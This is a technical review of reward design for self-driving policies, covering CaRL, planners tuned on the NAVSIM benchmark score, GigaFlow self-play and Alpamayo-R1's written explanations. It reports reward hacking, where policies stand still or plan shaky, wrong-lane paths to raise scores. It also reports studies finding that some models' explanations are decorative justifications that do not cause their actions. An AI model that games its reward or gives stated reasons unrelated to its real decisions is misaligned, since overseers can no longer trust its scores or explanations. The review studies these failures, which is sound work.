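$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in step $t$, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points and waiting earns none. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 while the car obeys a rule and lower when it doesn't. Driving in an oncoming lane sets one factor to 0, and speeding lowers another gradually, to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit. Other factors cover distance from the lane centre, discomfort and being within a second of a collision. A crash, a red-light violation or leaving the road ends the drive, and $T$ also deducts 1 point for a crash or red-light violation.

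The design still includes some shaping, such as the factor for staying near the lane centre. But a factor can only reduce the reward for moving forward, so a stationary car gets no reward for being well positioned.

The researchers trained policies with each reward and varied the batch size. The batch size is the number of simulated steps the algorithm averages over before it adjusts the policy, and large batches let many simulators run in parallel. The table gives CARLA driving scores out of 100, which reflect distance completed and infractions.

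| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Each figure averages five training runs. With the larger batch, the Roach policies got stuck standing still on many routes, collecting points for position and direction while they did so. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more steps removes the randomness that helps a policy escape this behaviour. CaRL's reward performed worse at the usual batch size, so a team that tested only that setting would have rejected it.

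They then trained CaRL for a week on one computer with eight graphics processors, using 300 million steps, about 30 times as many as earlier work. CaRL scored 64 on routes with staged hazards, such as another car running a red light. Roach scored 22, the imitation planner PlanT scored 62, and the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73. CaRL also had more training, a wider view of the road and different algorithm settings than Roach, so its 42-point lead doesn't come from the reward alone, and the batch-size experiment is better evidence about the reward.

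On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 in reactive traffic. It beat Diffusion Planner, by a wider margin in reactive traffic, and scored slightly below the rule-based PDM-Closed. CaRL relied on perfect information about its surroundings in both simulators, and it has not driven a real car.

CaRL's reward would fail the audit's parked-car check. On a 1 km training route, a car that crashes after 20 metres earns up to 2 points and loses 1, while a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty $T$ small so that a beginner would not lose points for trying to drive. But a crashed car also misses the points it would have earned on the rest of the route, and this loss grows with skill. A beginner that would have managed only another 20 metres loses 2 points, and a car that would have finished can lose nearly 100. This growing loss resembles the rising penalty that Knox and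 colleagues recommend, but it cannot exceed the reward for about 1 km of driving.

GigaFlow, a system trained by self-play, handles the same trade-offs by varying the weights at random during training.

### Training on the benchmark's own score

To raise the nuPlan score, Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version whose reward copied the benchmark's weights for progress, safety margin, speed limits and comfort. With twice as much training, it scored 93.9 in log replay and 93.1 in reactive traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed in both. In early CARLA experiments, the same kind of reward made driving worse because a stationary car earns the full reward for everything except progress. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it can't collect that reward by simply staying still.

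Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied this kind of training on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a four-second plan in log replay. Its original score is

$$S=s_{\text{collision}}\;s_{\text{road}}\;\frac{5\,s_{\text{progress}}+5\,s_{\text{margin}}+2\,s_{\text{comfort}}}{12}$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The first two reward avoiding collisions that are the car's fault and staying on the road, and $s_{\text{margin}}$ rewards keeping enough time to avoid a collision. The formula has no term for driving in the right direction. To confirm that this matters, the researchers shifted planned paths sideways into oncoming lanes and kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths that were otherwise nearly equal. The shifted cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way, and the mean score changed by 0.00002.

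They then compared released planners before and after reinforcement learning. For most of the planners, the reward was this score or something close to it. Heading jitter measures how much the planned path wobbles.

| Planner | Score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
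| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Four of the five planners scored higher while keeping to their lanes less well and planning shakier paths. The shakiness has almost no effect on their scores, partly because the simulator's controller smooths each plan before it is scored. The smaller ReCogDrive's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared in its plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 in the simulated motion. Comfort is also scored as pass or fail, and only 0.14% of the tested plans failed.

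Some of the improvement is real. NAVSIM's extended score, which does count direction and lane keeping, also rose for these planners, although DiffusionDrive's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The smaller ReCogDrive gained 0.019, less than half its gain on the original score. NoRD improved on every measure in the table, perhaps because it started from a weaker policy with more obvious faults to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may limit how strange its plans can get. Zhu and colleagues report that when a planner drives in closed loop, a gain can become a loss if the simulator uses a different method to convert plans into motion.

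### Changing the score

One remedy is to add what was missing to the score. Zhu and colleagues examined a planner that searches for the highest-scoring path, and found that driving direction got worse under the original score and slightly better under the extended one. The planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) learns from several scored alternatives for each scene, and its training includes driving direction, which the original score gives no weight. Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort mark with a continuous one helped less. The retrained DiffusionDrive kept its lead under all three continuous marks Zhu and colleagues tried, because these still measured the motion after smoothing.

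*HAD* (2026) keeps the parts of the score separate during training instead of adding them into one reward. This raised the extended score from 87.8 to 88.6 out of 100. A reward based only on distance reached 62.6, and scored 3.9 for consistent comfort between successive plans, compared with 84.5 for the combined score. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) shows what each group of terms adds. Safety terms alone produced few collisions but slow progress, and an extended score of 72.0. Adding progress raised it to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Both studies measured success with much the same terms they used in training, so the doubts that Zhu and colleagues raise could apply to their gains.

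### Rewards learned from human ratings

Researchers can also ask people which driving they prefer and train a network to predict the answers. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes the usual method. People see two simulated drives, $A$ and $B$, and choose the better one. The network gives each drive a total reward $R$, and training adjusts it until this formula matches their choices:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

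If $A$ scores 2 points more than $B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is 88%. The policy then trains on $R$ as its reward.

Waymo's public dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025) scores planners directly from human ratings. Each scene comes with three possible paths that raters scored from 0 to 10. A planner gets a path's full score if its plan is within a set distance of that path at three and five seconds. Further away, the score falls quickly, though never below 4. *NTR* (2026) gives the formula. Near a path rated 9, a plan at 1.2 times the allowed distance gets about 5.7, and beyond roughly 1.35 times it gets 4. A plan that is slightly too wide can therefore get the same score as one that hits a wall, so training a policy on this score alone would do little to favour the first.

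Gains from training on these ratings have been small so far. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) used 120 rated scenes to train a controller that adjusts how strongly a model's reasoning guides its driving. On 358 other scenes, the controller scored 8.30, about 0.06 above the best fixed setting. The 8.30 comes from the version that did best on those same 358 scenes, so it may be slightly too high.

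A supervising driver's takeover is another kind of rating, which companies with cars on the road already collect. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses the six seconds before a takeover as a bad example, and normal automated driving and the human's driving after the takeover as good ones. This teaches the planner to avoid situations that worry drivers, but people also take over for reasons unrelated to a mistake, such as a change of destination.

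*DriveReward* (2026) trains a reward model to predict the NAVSIM score, which is calculated by rule rather than learned from people. Training on the model's predictions raised a planner's driving score in CARLA from 40.2 to 51.4, but training on the calculated score worked better. The NAVSIM score also doesn't penalise driving on the wrong side of the road, so a model that predicts it accurately will have the same flaw.

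Knox and colleagues warn that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the correct one, but designers can still apply the parked-car test. A reward learned only from comparisons between pairs of drives may fail it. If people always prefer the drive without a crash, a reward gap of 7 points between the two drives already predicts their choice with 99.9% certainty, so training does little to widen the gap further. The network learns that a crash is worse than a delay, but it learns very little about whether a crash should cancel out 100 km of good driving or 75,000 km.

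## GigaFlow and learning to drive without human examples

GigaFlow, a simulator and training system built at Apple, produced a driving policy from rewards alone, without human driving logs. Copies of the same policy controlled every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, so engineers did not script the surrounding traffic. This method, self-play, had already produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train the policy over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, and the policy outscored the best earlier planners on three outside benchmarks. The main doubt is whether a policy trained only with copies of itself can share a road with people.

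### The simulator

GigaFlow runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The worlds use 128 maps, made by stretching, skewing and mirroring eight maps from the CARLA simulator. Each road user starts at a random place and gets a random destination, with up to three waypoints. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

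In one hour the system produces 7.2 million km of driving, or 42 years' worth, for less than $5 per million km. The full run took just under ten days and covered about 9,500 years of driving, so at that rate it cost less than $8,000. The system is this fast because it draws no images. It represents each road user as a rectangle on a map and detects collisions without calculating their effects on the cars.

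A driver's input is a list of numbers. It includes the driver's own speed, steering angle and position in the lane, the nearby traffic lights and stop lines, and points marking the lanes and road edges. It also gives the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users. It doesn't include where they are going or how careful they are, and the driver has no memory, so it can't infer these from how another car moves over a few seconds.

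Most simulated driving is uneventful and teaches the policy little. GigaFlow therefore discards the roughly 80% of steps whose outcomes almost exactly matched the critic network's predictions. This made training 2.3 times faster and, in a smaller experiment, also improved the final policy.

### Rewards and driving styles

The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. Most of the weights vary at random between drivers, and each driver receives its own weights as part of its input.

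| Event | Points | Variation between drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | 1 | Must come within 2 to 12 metres |
| Collision at $v$ metres per second | $-(c+0.1v)$ | $c$ from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | $-b$ | $b$ from 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | $-s$ | $s$ from 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or a sudden change in it | Up to −0.3 per step | Penalty can fall to 0 |
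| Position and direction in the lane | Small, at every step | Preferred position up to 0.5 metres off centre |
| Reversing | Small penalty | Varies 30-fold |
| Moving forward along the lane | Small bonus | None |
| Time spent moving | Very small penalty | None |

For a crash at 10 metres per second, the most cautious driver loses 4 points and the most reckless loses 1, the same amount it earns for reaching one waypoint. Even the larger penalty is far too small by the standard of Knox and colleagues' audit. The policy still learned to crash very rarely, perhaps because a skilled driver in the simulation can earn nearly all its points without taking risks.

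The random weights produce different kinds of drivers. Some are careful, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Vehicles range from 0.8 to 7 metres in length, with the shortest standing in for pedestrians, and they respond differently to the controls. The researchers also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. Once training was finished, the researchers could choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining.

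The behaviour a reward encourages depends on details of the simulated world, such as how long red lights last. Because later rewards count for less, a driver facing a long red light may score more by running it. The researchers therefore kept red lights to 10 seconds or less during training. They report that the policy still waited at much longer ones in the benchmarks.

### Results on outside benchmarks

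The researchers tested one policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a Waymo simulator that starts from recorded scenes. They did not train the policy on any benchmark's driving data.

| Benchmark | GigaFlow | Best earlier planner in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 (hand-written rules) |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92, or 94 as first published (hand-written rules) |
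| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 (hand-written rules) |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 (Diffusion-ES, which searches among generated paths) |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 (behaviour cloning) |

The researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, combining distance covered with the rate of collisions and road departures. The underlying counts also favour GigaFlow, whose policy collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for the cloned policy. GigaFlow's lead on nuPlan is small, but it was not trained for that benchmark's score. CaRL reached 93.1 only with a reward copied from that score.

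Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe some of these tests as driving "amidst recorded human drivers", which overstates how human the traffic was. In both nuPlan and Waymax, the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula used as a planner in Dauner's comparison, set the other cars' speeds, though in Waymax those cars at least followed paths that people had driven. The results are strong evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar streets and cars that drive differently from it, but they don't show how it drives among people.

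### The remaining failures

The researchers watched recordings of the collisions and sorted them by cause. There were 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was stationary or taking evasive action. The other two happened after other road users violated traffic lights.

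The GigaFlow policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers attribute 55.6% of them to unavoidable actions by the simulated traffic, such as swerving into the car, 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision already under way, and the remaining five collisions to their policy. In CARLA, traffic jams caused by the simulator's cars account for 33% of all infractions, people darting into the road for 20%, and imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights for 16%. The researchers judged their own system, though they published the videos.

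The GigaFlow policy also drove among copies of itself for much longer. It went more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, which included any collision or departure from the road. The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. But all 50 cars in each simulated world ran the same policy at its most cautious collision setting, made decisions 15 times a second and had perfect knowledge of nearby positions.

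In Waymax, the policy was at fault in five collisions. Each scene lasts eight seconds, so the whole test amounts to about 98 hours of driving, or one such collision every 20 hours. The scenes may be harder than ordinary driving, and odd behaviour by the simulated traffic contributed to some of the five collisions. Even so, the gap between 20 hours and 17.5 years suggests that much of the policy's safety in the long test came from driving among careful copies of itself.

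### Manoeuvres that nobody demonstrated

The reward directly encourages drivers to keep to their lanes and stop at red lights. It has no term for taking turns to merge, but the drivers learned to do this where lanes join. They also learned to turn left across oncoming traffic, clear gridlocks and make three-point turns around an accident. In one test, the policy changed its route because of an obstruction 156 metres ahead. In another, it moved briefly into the oncoming lane to escape a car accelerating towards it from behind.

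These skills appeared in stages. The researchers blocked all but one lane of a highway and repeated the test as training progressed. After 100 million steps of experience, cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided one another, but only those on the right, nearest the open lane, got through. Cars from the far lane began to merge successfully at around 10 billion steps, and all of them merged reliably at 100 billion, after about 90 million km of driving.

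### Near-crashes that driving logs lack

Driving logs record few dangerous situations. At the average American crash rate, the roughly 161,000 km of expert driving used in Waymo's experiment would include about 0.2 police-reported crashes.

In self-play, every car is driven badly at first, so the policy meets cars that cut in, stop dead or fail to yield, and a crash only loses it points. It learns from both sides of an encounter because it controls both cars. It can also brake in one simulated world and swerve in another, whereas a log contains only what the driver did. The reckless, blind and suddenly braking drivers keep such encounters from becoming rare as the policy improves.

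Self-play can only cover dangers that the simulator contains. GigaFlow has no ice, burst tyres or loose loads. It also could not have taught a car to recognise Elaine Herzberg from sensor data as she crossed the road in Tempe, because the simulator gives its drivers every road user's position and speed directly.

### A convention that people do not share

Suppose a car on a main road and a car joining from a side road will reach the same spot at the same time. Each can go or wait. In this invented scoring, going first earns 1 point, going second earns 0.9 because of the delay, and crashing loses 4. If both wait, they lose more time and earn 0.5 each. Each cell gives the main-road car's points first.

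| | Joining car goes | Joining car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Main-road car goes** | −4, −4 | 1, 0.9 |
| **Main-road car waits** | 0.9, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Two arrangements are stable. Either the main-road car always goes first or the joining car always does, and in both cases neither car gains by changing its choice alone. The two arrangements earn the same total reward, so the reward doesn't favour the one people use, and chance events early in training can decide which one the cars learn. Once most joining cars go first, main-road cars do best by waiting, which in turn rewards joining cars for going.

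If the other car waits with probability $q$, going is the better choice when

$$q-4(1-q)>0.5\,q+0.9\,(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is above about 0.91. Among copies that follow the joining-car-first convention, $q$ is close to 1 for a joining car, so it pulls out. If drivers on a real main road wait only one time in ten, the same action earns −3.5 points on average. The opposite encounter is safer but awkward, since the policy waits on the main road for a person who is also waiting.

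GigaFlow's mixture of driving styles offers some protection. A driver that often meets reckless drivers can't count on other cars to wait, so it has reason to check before going. But this teaches caution rather than the rule human drivers follow, and too much caution leaves both cars waiting.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports almost exactly this test, run at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The researchers trained GigaFlow-style policies on a map of Tartu and built 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The same policy drove both cars. No pair collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the order changed in only one encounter. The policy had evidently learned to settle who goes first without using the stop lines that human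 drivers go by.

It treated pedestrians similarly. When someone was waiting at a crossing, it stopped 39% of the time. When someone was already walking across, it usually passed behind them without stopping, but 15% of the time it drove across in front of them. It did develop the human habit of changing to the correct lane before turning. It did this in 127 of 128 tests, although only one to three seconds before left turns.

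The tested version of the Tartu policy had about a tenth as many parameters as GigaFlow's and 57 years of practice, and its training included no penalty for passing a stop line without yielding. It scored 29 on CARLA's official routes, where GigaFlow scored 93, partly because it sometimes avoided red lights by driving round the stop line in the oncoming lane. A larger policy might behave better, but more practice alone gives it no incentive to go through a junction in the order human drivers would.

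GigaFlow's own policy also drives differently from people. Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge rates how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. GigaFlow scored 0.62, ahead of several systems trained on human data, while recorded human driving scored 0.72. Traffic that never moves scores 0.50, so the scale's useful range is narrower than it looks. On the part that compares speeds, GigaFlow scored 0.26, below every compared system trained on human driving.

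### Anchoring self-play to human driving

A policy can learn from a little human data which of several workable conventions people use. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) added a penalty based on such data to self-play, a method called human-regularised self-play. The policies became more human-like and coordinated better with replayed human drivers. But the simulator was so slow that five days of training produced only 140 million steps in 200 scenes.

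Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with 20 billion steps and asked how much human data it needs. They first trained a small policy $\tau$, the anchor, by behaviour cloning. They then trained the main policy $\pi_\theta$ by self-play, with this penalty added to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\right]$$

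The sum runs over the possible actions $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the anchor and the policy both give waiting at the merge a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0. If the policy instead gives it 0.1, the sum is about 1.8. The average covers situations that the policy gets into, whereas the imitation term in Waymo's experiment applied only where human drivers had been.

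The rest of the reward was 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The researchers tested the policies in log replay on 10,000 new scenes. SMART, the imitation system in the last row, learned from the full Waymo dataset.

| Training | Human data | Collisions the car caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
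| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of driving data reduced the number of collisions the car caused by two-thirds, and more data added little. The remaining crashes were also milder. The change in speed on impact exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of crashes with self-play alone and in 2.0% with an anchor. The videos show anchored cars leaving larger gaps and giving way at junctions, where cars trained by self-play alone squeezed through at speed. However, the anchored cars left the road about twice as often, which cancels part of the gain.

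Log replay favours human-like driving, because a policy that stays near the recorded driver's position is less likely to meet a replayed car unexpectedly. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, fewer than any anchored policy, but did worse among copies of themselves. A low collision rate in replay therefore doesn't prove that a policy has learned to negotiate. The unanchored policy's reward was also much cruder than GigaFlow's, so that policy's aggression is weak evidence of how GigaFlow's policy would treat people.

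*SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger anchor, a model trained on the whole Waymo dataset. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that this model takes a lot of compute to run, which limited *SPACeR*'s training to a billion steps. They also criticise GigaFlow's nine reward terms for taking a lot of work to tune, although GigaFlow's developers call the same reward minimalistic.

### From the simulator to the road

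GigaFlow's drivers know the exact position of the nearest road users, even those behind a parked van. GigaFlow adds noise to the car's own state, limits how many road users it observes and hides a random share of the map, but it does not model objects blocking the view. The training also includes nothing like the changing labels produced by Uber's software, or a car that disappears in glare. nuPlan and Waymax include some real perception errors, which the policy handled well, but other software had already turned the sensor data into objects.

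*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training policies on simulated camera images. A teacher with perfect information helps train the policies, and a further step adapts their perception to real images. The paper reports that the policies, trained without human driving paths as examples, achieve competitive results on two benchmarks built from real sensor data.

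GigaFlow also simplifies the physics. It calculates movement with a bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, and it caps acceleration and never lets tyres slide. Sisask and colleagues found that a policy can easily come to depend on such simplifications. In their simulator, early policies took bends at speeds no real car could manage, so the researchers added limits on tyre grip. They also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including the variation in the policy's inputs. Before this change, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another simulator, because they steered too much or too little. A policy that can fail on moving between simulators will probably also have trouble in a real car with worn tyres and delayed brakes.

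The simulated pedestrians may be the hardest part of GigaFlow to correct. They are very small vehicles that follow the same bicycle model and earn the same kinds of rewards as the other vehicles, so they can't step sideways off a kerb or wave a driver through. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics, rewards and goals, also without human demonstrations. This should make their movements more realistic, but it is unclear whether they will share people's expectations about who goes first.

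Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested GigaFlow's policy only in simulation and say that claims about real driving can't be made until there is work on transferring it to the road. Cornelisse and colleagues also call transfer an open question and report no road trials. The Tartu group plans to put a self-play policy in a real car, on the same streets the policy trained on, but considers its policies' rates of collision and leaving the road too high to do so yet.

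## Alpamayo-R1, a driving model trained to state its reasons

GigaFlow's policy outputs only actions, so its developers had to watch recordings to work out why it crashed. Alpamayo-R1, a research model that NVIDIA introduced in October 2025, writes a short explanation before each planned path, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. Wang, Luo and colleagues argue in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that stating causes improves driving in rare situations and lets people check the car's decisions. This check works only if the explanation gives the real cause of the path. In a 2026 test of a later Alpamayo model, changing the explanation had no measurable effect on the path.

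### From a language model to a planned path

Training starts with Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model already trained on 3.7 million questions about images and videos, including 24,700 about driving. On LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, it scored 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for the best of five other models.

In the next stage, the model learns to drive by imitation, from a collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. A path consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, and the model predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each. It first learns to output these 128 numbers one after another, as it would output words. A smaller network, the action expert, then learns to produce them all together by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a realistic path:

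$$a_{t+\delta}=a_t+\delta\,v(a_t,\,o,\,e)$$

Here $a_t$ is the unfinished list of accelerations and curvatures, and $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished path) in five steps of $\delta=0.2$. The network's output $v$ is the direction in which to change the numbers. It learned to predict this direction from recorded paths with noise mixed in, by predicting the way back to the original paths. The network's inputs include the camera images and the car's recent motion, together called $o$, and the explanation $e$, which the model learns to write in the third stage.

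Flow matching raised the share of plans with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%. In simulation, it also increased the distance the car drove between events that were its fault, from 0.59 km to 1.27 km.

### Explanations as training data

The third stage is supervised learning on 700,000 clips with written explanations. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), earlier datasets contained many explanations that were useless for driving. Some gave sunny weather or a wide road as the reason for a manoeuvre. Others cited events that had not happened yet, because the labellers had watched the whole clip.

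NVIDIA's labellers therefore first list possible causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. Then they watch the next six seconds, choose the manoeuvre from a fixed list, and write an explanation that links the manoeuvre only to causes they have already listed. They also have to prefer the immediate cause, so if a car is third in the queue at a red light, they write that it is stopping for the car in front. Because this is slow, NVIDIA planned for people to verify only about a tenth of the data and had vision-language models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

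Neither the human labellers nor GPT-5 knew why the recorded drivers acted as they did. A driver who slowed near a cyclist, for example, may have been looking for a parking space. The labels are therefore plausible guesses, and a model trained to imitate them learns to write the same kind of guess.

For each clip, training raises the probability of the explanation and the path together, which splits into two terms:

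$$\log\pi_\theta(e,a\mid o)=\log\pi_\theta(e\mid o)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,e)$$

The first term scores the explanation $e$, and the second scores the path given the images, the car's motion and the explanation. A model can do well on the second term without using $e$ if the images and the motion are enough to predict the path.

The researchers measured what the explanations added by training models of the same size on the same clips to produce different outputs. The table gives the path error in metres over six seconds for models with 0.5 billion parameters that also received the route. Each model proposed six paths, and the error was measured only on the one closest to the human driver's.

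| Trained to output | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Basic movements and path | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Explanation and path | 0.794 | 0.868 |

The explanations reduced the error by about 5% on ordinary scenes and 12% on hard ones. But on hard scenes, labels such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", which name a movement but not its cause, also produced just over half of that gain. Counting only the best of six paths is also generous, since a car can follow only one.

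The closed-loop results changed between versions of the paper. For the first version, the researchers tested the models in 75 demanding scenes in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, with other traffic replayed from recorded drives. The model trained with explanations left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the path-only model, and had close encounters in 3%, compared with 4%, a difference of about one scene. When they counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the two models drove almost equally far between events (0.87 km and 0.86 km). In the January 2026 revision, Wang and colleagues claim a 35% reduction in close encounters, and their abstract no longer mentions leaving the road.

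### Rewarding the explanation, the path and their agreement

After supervised learning, the model's explanations sometimes named things that were not in the scene or contradicted its path. The last stage of training is meant to correct this with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several explanations, each paired with a path. Training then makes the pairs with above-average total reward more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model.

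Part of the reward is for the explanation. Another model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason, compares it with the reference explanation for the clip and gives it 0 to 5 points, with full marks if both the manoeuvre and the causes match. Another part is for agreement between the explanation and the path. A program converts the path into basic movements, works out which movements the explanation describes, and gives 1 point if the two match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. The rest depends only on the path, with penalties for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

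The researchers added these rewards one at a time to a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The results are for the model's most likely output in an open-loop test.

| Training | Explanation score | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + explanation reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + agreement reward | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
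| + safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding explanations alone, as in the second row, made them score much higher, but fewer of them matched the path. The agreement reward reversed this decline in matching and also reduced the path error. Most of the fall in close encounters came with the safety reward, so better explanations alone did not make the plans much safer.

The paper's headline gains of 45% in explanation quality and 37% in agreement come from the third row. With the safety reward, which produced the safest plans, the gains are 42% and 34%. The explanation scores in this table come from the same kind of grader that supplied the reward, and people did not rate the explanations independently, so the scores show that the model learned to satisfy the grader.

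### A good explanation for the wrong reason

The agreement reward can catch a contradiction between the model's explanation and its planned path. In one of the paper's examples, the supervised model's explanation has the car stop at a stop sign and then drive on, but the planned path stops halfway and never continues. After training with the agreement reward, the car stops and drives on once the junction is clear.

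The scoring can't detect an explanation that names the right manoeuvre but the wrong cause. In an invented example, a car is following a van towards a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and the van brakes. The model writes that the car is slowing to yield to the pedestrian, and its planned path slows smoothly. The grader gives 5 points because the reference explanation also mentions the pedestrian. The program gives 1 point for agreement because the car slows in both the text and the path, and the path is close to the human driver's. But the action expert may have responded only to the van's brake lights. If so, the next day, with no van ahead, the model could write the same sentence about the pedestrian while the path continues over the crossing.

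This is causal confusion, made harder to detect because the explanation would reassure an engineer looking for it. The agreement check would flag the second drive, but only after the model had planned to drive through.

An engineer could look for the fault by removing the van from the first scene and keeping the pedestrian. If the planned path then no longer included slowing down, the explanation had named the wrong cause. Removing the pedestrian instead would not settle the matter, since a good driver would still slow for the van.

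### Changing the words or the image

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from September 2026, calls for tests of this kind. It warns that when a model derives the text and the path from the same visual features, the text may only justify the action afterwards.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports such a test on Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, and on another driving model, OpenREAD. It describes the models' explanations as "functionally decorative". The researchers replaced the explanation with text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical whenever the model had either the camera images or the car's past motion. Removing the explanation also changed little. In Alpamayo 1.5 the explanation had no measurable influence under any condition, while in OpenREAD it had a small influence once the images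 were removed.

Some of this insensitivity is desirable. If the cameras show a clear road and a faulty sentence calls for an emergency stop, the car should rely on the cameras. An explanation could also be accurate without affecting the car's path, if the same pedestrian in the image causes both the sentence and the braking. Replacing the text therefore tests whether the path depends on it, but can't establish whether the stated reason is the real cause.

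*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes a method that addresses both questions. It alters the meaning of the explanation and measures the change in the path. Separately, it edits the image to remove the object named in the explanation, has the model generate a new explanation and path, and compares them with the originals.

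A human evaluation points to the same weakness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes explanations that improve driving from explanations that reflect how the model decided. When people rated a leading driving model's explanations, the higher-rated explanations did not consistently come with better paths. The paper's training method improved its measure of faithfulness by 4% over existing methods for aligning explanations with actions, and by 18% over training on path error alone. Pavone also co-authored Alpamayo-R1, so the paper's criticism comes partly from inside that project.

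These findings are consistent with Alpamayo-R1's lower path errors. Learning to write about a half-hidden cyclist may make the network better at detecting cyclists, which can improve the path even if the path doesn't depend on the finished sentence. If so, explanations are useful mainly as training data, and a car might drive about as well without writing them.

### The case for explanations in rare situations

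NVIDIA (2026) presents such models as a solution for situations that a car's training did not cover. A policy trained only to imitate drivers may never have seen a worker waving traffic round a fallen tree. A vision-language model has probably learned from text and images what the gesture and the blocked road mean, and explanations could help it apply that knowledge to driving.

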